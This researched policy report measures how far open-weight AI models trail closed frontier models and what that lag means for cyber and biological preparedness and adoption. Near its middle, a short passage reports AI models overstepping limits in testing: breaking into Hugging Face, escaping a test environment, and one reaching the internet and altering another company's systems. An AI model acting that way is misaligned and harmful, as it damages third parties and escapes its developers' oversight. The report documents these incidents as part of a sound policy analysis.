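Epoch estimates a longer lag in cybersecurity. On the cybersecurity version of its index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between March's GPT-5.4 (157) and April's GPT-5.5 (162). They put the lag at six to seven months and warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. By October, the best closed models had reached 171.

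These evaluations did not produce a comparable lag in months for biology, the field in which Amodei fears open weights most. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check the answers for accuracy.

### Why the figures disagree

Many people have measured how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it equalled GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of coding, web research and customer service into its own composite, on which GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2's release.

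| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Three weeks to two months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Composite of agent tasks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
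| CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of tasks. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, trailed the closed frontier by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 58% of which is agent work and short coding problems. On Epoch's broader index, scaling01's preliminary score for K3 put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues found K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 on their composite, though they still preferred Fable for their daily work. In a joint hacking assessment that CAISI (2026) published with UK AISI, however, K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

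Developers tend to publish the tests on which they do well. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about two months behind the closed frontier, while CAISI found it was eight months behind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to build a working attack from a flaw. A developer can therefore honestly claim parity based on finding flaws even if its model is months behind at exploiting them.

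The measured lag is longer on private tests than on public ones, partly because some developers train on material that resembles the public tests, and partly because many public tests are now too easy to separate strong models. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test, they scored 91.4% and 92.9%.

Elicitation can change a result almost as much as the choice of test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*. They tested 26 models on the defensive job of reading a report about an intrusion and writing a rule that detects it. The test allows 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out gets zero for the task, even for the parts it had already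 done correctly. DeepSeek-V4-flash ran out on 12 of 50 tasks. With a limit high enough for it to finish, its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

Under the 70-message limit, the best open-weight and closed models already scored about the same. With 300 messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 for about $2, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 for about $50. Garg and colleagues treat the leading models as tied. They did not test Fable or Mythos, so the comparison leaves out the top of the closed frontier, but the lag on some useful work may be close to zero.

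A less obvious reason the estimates disagree is that they use different dates. Epoch measured its lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 up to October, but Z.ai had announced the model on August 14, when the closed models it resembled were about four to five months old. If the lag is measured up to the announcement instead, Epoch's cyber figure falls within UK AISI's range. Epoch's general average also includes the days between open-weight releases, whereas Raschka's 64 days are the lag for a single favourable release.

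The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model of January 2025, 130 days behind. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly gives 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and R1, measured from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open-weight model does. Cloutier and colleagues measured 8.5 months for the same comparison, because on their composite score the January version of R1 was still 12 points short and only the May version caught up.

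### The dispute over CAISI's method

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by eight months drew the most criticism. Brand and Lambert (2026) argue in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three tests produced most of the gap and that each has a problem. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

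CAISI's weighting of the tests strengthens this objection. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, split equally among the tests in that field. Of the nine tests it ran on V4 Pro, CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only one for hacking, ARC-AGI-2 was the only one for abstract reasoning, and PortBench was one of two for software. The three disputed tests therefore carried roughly half the weight in V4 Pro's results.

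Part of the criticism has a good answer. CAISI committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick those on which a Chinese model did badly. It needs some private tests because developers can train on public ones. Its July evaluation of GLM-5.2 also found a hacking gap on ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the available points, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. UK AISI used its own tasks and reached the same conclusion as CAISI, that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matches that of Opus 4.6.

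Brand and Lambert's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that CAISI and Epoch both run models in simple, standard set-ups, with basic tools and a fixed budget of tokens. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which manage files, tools and long tasks. For example, PortBench scores suggest that models struggle to translate a program into another programming language, yet developers had used AI to port Bun, a widely used software tool, with a million lines of changes.

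CAISI reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that V4 Pro was running properly. This multiple-choice test would reveal a faulty installation, but not a set-up that handicaps the model on long practical tasks. UK AISI acknowledges a similar weakness in its own testing. It made no special effort to get the most from open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

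Better set-ups would raise the scores of both open-weight and closed models, but it is unclear which would gain more. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to closed ones in real use than the tests suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further away. Given the weighting and the estimated hacking score, eight months is probably best treated as the upper end of V4 Pro's lag. UK AISI's five-month figure for narrow cyber tasks supports this, but its network attack test does not.

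### Whether the lag is shrinking

The clearest evidence of a shrinking lag comes from UK AISI. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and by July 2026 the lag was 4 to 7 months. Its December result showed no further narrowing. On Epoch's general index, the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

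Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into periods, each of which begins when a closed model introduces a new kind of ability. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they say began the period of reliable agents. They see the catch-up time halving with each period. This is weak evidence for predicting the next period, because there have been only three so far and each was measured with a different set of tests.

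One extrapolation of the lag has already failed. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post, extended the trend of one index and half-jokingly predicted that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026, about six months after the post was written. The post warned that a single measure does not give the whole picture, and repeated the exercise with 18 separate tests. When the date came, Raschka's estimate of the lag was 93 days.

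Forecasts that open-weight models would catch up slowly have not done well either. In July, scaling01 used Epoch's index to project that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its release. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and UK AISI then found it level with Mythos 5 in hacking tests. Both results come from different measures than the one scaling01 used, but they suggest that Chinese models are catching up faster than the forecast projected.

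### What determines the length of the lag

Catching up is easier than leading because once a closed model has a new capability, other developers know it is possible and can often work out how it was done. Cloutier and colleagues describe how OpenAI's work on reasoning spread. OpenAI published part of the underlying research, and by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing on the same idea, before OpenAI released o1-preview in September. DeepSeek had an open-weight reasoning model four months later.

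Trailing developers can also learn directly from the leading models through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's outputs or using the stronger model to grade their model's answers. Anthropic has several times traced large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese companies, as scaling01 notes. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

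It is uncertain how much distillation contributes to the narrowing gap. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to scaling01, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. This is consistent with a surge in distillation, but also with heavier tuning to popular tests or with following being easier than leading, and scaling01 does not claim to have separated these explanations.

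Computing power works in the opposite direction. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American export controls are one reason for the imbalance, although some chips still reach China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia.

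Chinese developers have partly made up for the chip shortage by improving the models they already have. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2 and built it on the same base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the initial and usually most expensive stage. A chip shortage may therefore delay the next large training run, but it does not stop progress between large runs.

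Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

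If that happened and no other developer filled the gap, the lag would grow to well over a year just before each new release, even if every new model were only two months behind the closed frontier when it came out. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect, so the December measurements cannot yet show the rule's effect.

The measured lag also depends on how long closed developers wait before releasing a model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it launched to selected partners. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller version of Mythos. If analysts had counted from the end of training, the lag would have been almost four months longer.

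Pre-deployment review affects the measured lag between closed and open-weight models, which critics cite when they question such review. If a review delays a closed model by a month while open-weight developers keep to their schedules, the measured lag shrinks by a month, even though no open-weight model has improved. The delay could also slow open-weight developers a little, since they cannot distil a model before they have access to it.

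## The preparation time that review can provide

When a closed model shows a dangerous skill in testing, a model that anyone can download will probably show the same skill some months later. Reviewers can warn the people who will have to cope with it, and those people can use the closed model to prepare. This is the strongest argument for reviewing closed models while open-weight models trail them, and it applies even if nobody can stop the skill from spreading.

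In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep terrorists away from a model able to help a novice attack the power grid would therefore have to watch more and more people and machines. Toner expects this to fail and to damage freedom. She would treat the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply, so societies should also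 reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

Toner thinks that slowing the spread of capabilities a little, or learning earlier which ones are coming, would lengthen the buffer. Review can do the second if its findings reach people who can act on them. UK AISI publishes many of its findings, but the American framework is secret, so a water company that is not a trusted partner may learn nothing from a government test.

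### How long the window lasts

The preparation window is the time defenders have between first access to a capability and its arrival in an open-weight model. For a closed model that goes through American review, it has three parts:

$$W = G + P + L$$

G is the government's review, P is the phase in which only trusted partners also have the model, and L is the capability lag after public release.

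Suppose the government takes one month and the partners have two. With UK AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking, the window lasts between 7 months (1 + 2 + 4) and 10 months (1 + 2 + 7). If an open-weight model matched each closed model on its release day, the lag would be zero and the window would last 3 months.

Only the lag was measured, and only for hacking. The one month is the maximum under Executive Order 14409. The two months for partners is an assumption, but it is close to what happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave partners that model on April 7, 2026, was still withholding models of that class from the public on June 2, and had released Mythos 5 by June 12.

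On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. That was about five months after the release of Mythos 5 and seven months after partners received Mythos Preview. Seven months only approximates the preparation time, because UK AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview.

The simple sum probably overstates how much time review adds, because it assumes that three months of review and restricted access also delay the open-weight model by three months. If open-weight developers keep to their own schedules, the lag after release shrinks to between 1 and 4 months, and the window lasts 4 to 7 months, the same as without review. Review would still help by keeping the closed model from attackers for the first three of those months.

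| Case | Government review | Trusted partners | Lag after release | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's lag, short end | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| UK AISI's lag, long end | 1 month | 2 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| No lag | 1 month | 2 months | 0 | 3 months |
| Open-weight developers keep to their own schedules | 1 month | 2 months | 1 to 4 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Mythos Preview to Kimi K3.1 Pro | None under the order, which came later | About 2 months | About 5 months | About 7 months |

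### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The founding partners in the restricted release, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organisations had access in the first weeks. Anthropic made this decision itself, two months before the executive order, so the best example of a preparation window came about largely without the American review framework.

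Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The project's roughly 200 partners are a small fraction of that number, but many of them maintain software that everyone else uses.

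By October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws that the project had uncovered between April and July. That is a count of discoveries, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. The company's records for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, show how few flaws get that far. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals up to November 2:

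| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. In May the company said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

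Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is much harsher. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidate flaws grew by almost 12,000. Garrity also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

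Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates is unfair to the maintainers, who never received most of them. But even on Anthropic's higher figure, most of the reported open-source flaws remained unpatched after seven months of early access. Garrity adds that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that he traced to Anthropic. Perhaps most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or few attackers yet had a model that could exploit them. The months after Kimi's release should help show which explanation is right.

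Companies that fix their own code can move faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, so defenders do not always need early access to the most capable model.

Defenders can also keep an advantage after public release. Since October, Anthropic has offered vetted security teams three levels of access with weaker safeguards than the public gets. In a trial of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, described by The Hacker News, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for teams with basic defensive access. They blocked none for teams authorised to simulate attacks, and the model completed 34 of the tasks. Those teams keep their lead over the public until an open-weight model catches up, but teams with only defensive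 access gain much less.

### The government clearinghouse

The executive order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check reports and help distribute patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Department of War, in voluntary collaboration with industry, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

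In principle, a clearinghouse could relieve the bottleneck that Project Glasswing exposed. If five companies scan the same program with similar models, its maintainers may receive five reports of the same flaw. A clearinghouse could merge the reports, discard false ones and tell hospitals or utilities which patch to install first. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that this would be "real value if it is executed well".

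She and other specialists doubted that it would be. Reports go through a system at Carnegie Mellon University that Moussouris said has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so they could wait for weeks or months. Most researchers will still report flaws directly to the company or volunteers responsible for the software. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for foreign governments and criminals.

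Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism. Companies may also have reason not to participate. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws.

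At the launch, the White House said that the clearinghouse was already receiving intelligence and prioritising patches, CyberScoop reported. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found little public information about how it worked, and Moussouris urged officials to set a baseline so that outsiders could judge the results. Without figures on how many flaws have been fixed, there is no way to tell whether Gold Eagle has made the preparation window more useful.

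### Whether organisations can patch in time

A patch protects an organisation only after the organisation installs it. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its annual report on data breaches. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier.

Suppose a trusted partner finds a serious flaw on the first day it has the model. If a patch takes two weeks and installation takes 43 days, a typical organisation is protected after 57 days, just before the two-month partner phase ends. It would be safe even if an open-weight model matched the closed one on release day. But this assumes no delay in checking or reporting the flaw. By convention, software developers usually have up to 90 days before details become public. If the patch takes all 90 days, installation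 finishes after about four and a half months. That is within the 7-month window, counted from the start of the partner phase, but not within the 3-month one.

These sums describe the median, but the slower organisations are the problem. The organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. Many of these organisations would probably still be exposed even after a 10-month window. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Organisations may have sped up since then, but they also have many more patches to install.

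Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write an attack for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. It also cites the security company Mandiant's finding that patches arrived, on average, seven days after the first attacks. Releasing a large number of patches may therefore protect organisations that install them immediately while making organisations that take longer easier to attack.

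Some defences depend less on speed because, unlike patches, they can be put in place before anyone finds the flaws they help against. Among these, Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs. An early warning gives managers a reason to pay for these measures.

### Biology

Biological misuse is harder to prepare for, because testing and manufacturing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software. There is also no measured lag for biology to put into the formula.

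Early warnings have nevertheless led to action in this field. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) describes how Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because, after testing Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training to obtain and use biological weapons. Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, expected other developers to reach the same level soon and argued that the world was not ready.

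Toner, who notes that she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests that governments could use this kind of buffer to stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, expand disease monitoring, and invest in broad treatments or a universal flu vaccine. Seven to ten months might be enough to buy masks or tighten screening. A universal vaccine would take far longer, so a warning could only allow that work to start earlier.

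Screening is promising because it works whatever model an attacker uses. Adler acknowledges that obtaining laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, though he does not think it safe to rely on this. If materials are the main obstacle, tighter controls on them would protect people even after open-weight models caught up. Some preparation is therefore possible in biology, but governments should begin most of it without waiting for a test result.

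### When the warning could fail

A forecast based on past lags can be wrong after a sudden jump in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro largely matched the jumps of April 2026 after the usual lag, but one case is weak evidence about the next. If open-weight developers need two years to match some future jump, defenders will have prepared too early, which usually does little harm.

It would be worse if someone found a way to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner lists this among the ways her strategy could fail, because it might leave no buffer. Smaller gains of this kind are common, since a better set-up alone can raise a model's score.

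An open-weight model could also reach a dangerous capability first, as GLM-5.3's lead on one test of finding known flaws suggests. The lag in the formula would then be negative. If the open-weight model came out four months before the public release of its closed equivalent, W would be 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, and attackers would have the capability a month before government reviewers saw it in a closed model. This is less likely because developers of closed models often have stronger models that they haven't released, but reviewing closed models offers no protection if it happens.

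Public release may also help imitators catch up, since they can then train on the closed model's outputs. Restricting the model to partners prevents most of this for a time. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities on the day it gave partners access, and rivals learned from the announcement that such abilities were possible. Adler thinks leading developers have few technical secrets left and that others can often match a new system within months. Publishing a warning therefore probably shortens the preparation time somewhat, but a warning that only a few companies hear leaves everyone else unprepared. For software that thousands of organisations must patch, publication seems worth the lost time.

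A different objection is that some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while closed models were being tested, before a preparation window could help. In one, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes another, in which an outside testing company misconfigured a test and Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 was able to reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after releasing the model publicly. The open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, but it did not break into anyone else's systems.

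The formula measures how long defenders have before outsiders can misuse a capability freely. It does not cover harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. Toner likewise excludes loss of control over AI systems from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

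## Who uses open-weight models, and for what

In the last full week of November 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from developers to hundreds of AI models, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). But they accounted for only about 1% of AI spending by American businesses that use the finance company Ramp, according to *Addressing myths on business AI spend* by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026). Both figures can be right, because the first measures tokens processed for OpenRouter's customers and the second measures spending by Ramp's. Each leaves out some AI use, so neither alone shows how much has moved beyond the reach of closed-model review.

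### Tokens on routing services

A routing service, or router, lets a developer use models from many companies through one account. The router sends each request to a company that runs the model the developer chose, and it logs the number of tokens. It can therefore calculate each model's share of tokens precisely, but only among its own customers.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenRouter staff and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the first large study of such logs. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, concentrating on the year to November 2025. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their share averaged 13.0% over the year, about the same as the 13.7% for open-weight models from elsewhere. Usage rose when developers released strong new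 models and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests that customers were not just trying them out.

The open-weight share was 31% in the first week of December 2025. OpenRouter put it at 73% in the week of November 9, 2026, and at 78% two weeks later. Aubakirova and colleagues had thought that the share had settled at roughly 30%.

Closed-model traffic still grew as its share fell. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the same year. If closed models had 69% of the first total and 22% of the second, their weekly traffic rose almost fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion, while open-weight traffic rose more than a hundredfold, from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion.

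Much of the growth came from agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as file editors. At each step, an agent usually resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model, and the router counts that text again. In October, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average request from a human user. In November, agents made 21% of requests but used 79% of tokens, up from 19% of tokens in December 2025. A model that becomes popular for long coding jobs can therefore gain a large share of tokens without gaining many users.

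OpenRouter classifies an account key as an agent from seven signals, including how often it uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. A person may still be closely supervising an agent identified this way. Kharazian found that businesses on Ramp used 6.3% of their weekly tokens on Sundays in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. He concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. This is compatible with OpenRouter's count if employees start agents in the morning and check on them during the day.

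### Chinese models and open-weight models

Most of the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter goes to Chinese models. *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), an account of OpenRouter's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers were in China and together had 83% of open-weight tokens. If that share held in late November, the seven companies' open-weight models handled about 65% of all tokens on the platform (0.78 × 0.83).

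Press reports give a lower figure. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, to Chinese models in the week to November 22. But the 111 trillion covers only the six Chinese models among the nine most popular models, so it leaves out all less popular Chinese models.

Some reports also present OpenRouter's numbers as worldwide totals. In *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) wrote that "AI models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens" in a week of October, but that was OpenRouter's total. Chu's comparison of 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models with 19.0 trillion for American ones leaves about 66 trillion not assigned to any country, presumably because it too counts only the models at the top of the ranking.

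The Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic also does not measure how far American companies have adopted Chinese models, because more than half of the platform's usage in 2025 came from outside the United States. Aubakirova and colleagues had to infer location from billing addresses, which can mislead when a multinational company pays for all its offices from one account.

Whether a model is Chinese is also a poor guide to whether it is open-weight. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed Chinese model for its first weeks, until the company published the weights. The American companies OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have all published weights, so a customer can move from Claude to an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss without using a Chinese one.

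### Other gateways

Two other companies that route requests for developers report the same trend, at different levels. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, whose customers build websites and applications. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, runs a gateway with more corporate customers. Its index draws on data from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts, so this comparison excludes requests a company makes to Claude under its own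 contract with Anthropic, even if they pass through the gateway.

The rise at Databricks is stronger evidence of wide adoption than the one at OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers chose a product whose main attraction is easy switching between models, and many are hobbyists or small firms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) does not use OpenRouter to measure open-model adoption, for the related reason that OpenRouter's figures lean towards models that customers cannot easily get elsewhere. Databricks' customers mostly bought its software for other purposes. A fourfold rise among them in four months suggests that the use of open-weight models has spread beyond enthusiasts, although these models still handled less than a third of the tokens.

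### Spending

Measured in money, open-weight models have a far smaller share. On OpenRouter itself, closed models still take nearly three-quarters of what customers pay. If they earn 75% of the money on 27% of the tokens, and open-weight models earn 25% on 73%, the average closed token costs about eight times as much:

$$\frac{75/27}{25/73} \approx 8.1$$

This is an average over different kinds of work, so it is not the discount a customer would get by switching on a particular task.

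Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business AI, shows a similar gap. Open-source models (in effect, open-weight ones) had 19% of business usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Menlo is a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the success of closed models, but its figures still show open-weight use growing.

Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a company as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Ramp estimates open-weight use from payments to model-serving platforms, which run many different models and sell access to them. The share of AI-spending businesses that paid such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June (Ramp, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026) and 6.1% in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*,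 2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports 6.4% for August, or 3.6% of all businesses in the sample.

This measure can overstate or understate adoption. The platforms also sell closed models, so a company that pays a platform may never have used an open-weight model, and Ramp thinks true adoption is probably lower than its figure. But the measure misses companies that run open-weight models on their own machines and so don't pay a platform. Kharazian's 1% figure for December measures spending on open-source models more directly, but it also excludes self-hosted use.

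Spending is a good guide to AI companies' income but not to how much work models do. A business that moved half its tokens to an open-weight model costing an eighth as much would record only 11% of its spending as open-weight, because it would spend 8 dollars on closed models for every dollar on open ones. If its closed models cost 20 times as much as its open ones, the open half would account for less than 5% of spending.

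### Downloads

Download counts include the people whom routers and payment records miss, those who run models themselves. Most of the data come from Hugging Face.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million.

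In this count, a download is any request for a model's files. Automated tests that fetch the same small model thousands of times can therefore add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Lambert and Brand still find that downloads broadly agree with other evidence about which country's models are gaining.

Downloads and OpenRouter usage differ more for individual models. In January 2026 Meta's Llama models no longer appeared among the leading open-weight models on OpenRouter, although Llama had about 476 million cumulative downloads by March and developers were still building on it. Qwen dominated downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open-weight models on OpenRouter. The main reason for the difference is model size. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, small enough for many personal computers,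 account for about three-quarters of downloads. OpenRouter's customers don't need to save memory and can pick much larger models.

Longpre and colleagues tried harder to remove automatic traffic. They used Hugging Face's internal records of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, counted each user at most once a day for each model, and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. Old models still appeared implausibly popular. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, regularly downloaded an obsolete Meta model for testing. For many comparisons, they therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

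After that correction, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. Unaffiliated users had the largest share, 33.8%, and many of them publish altered versions of other people's models. These figures also include image, speech and video models, so they are not directly comparable with Lambert and Brand's, which cover only language models.

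### Scientific papers

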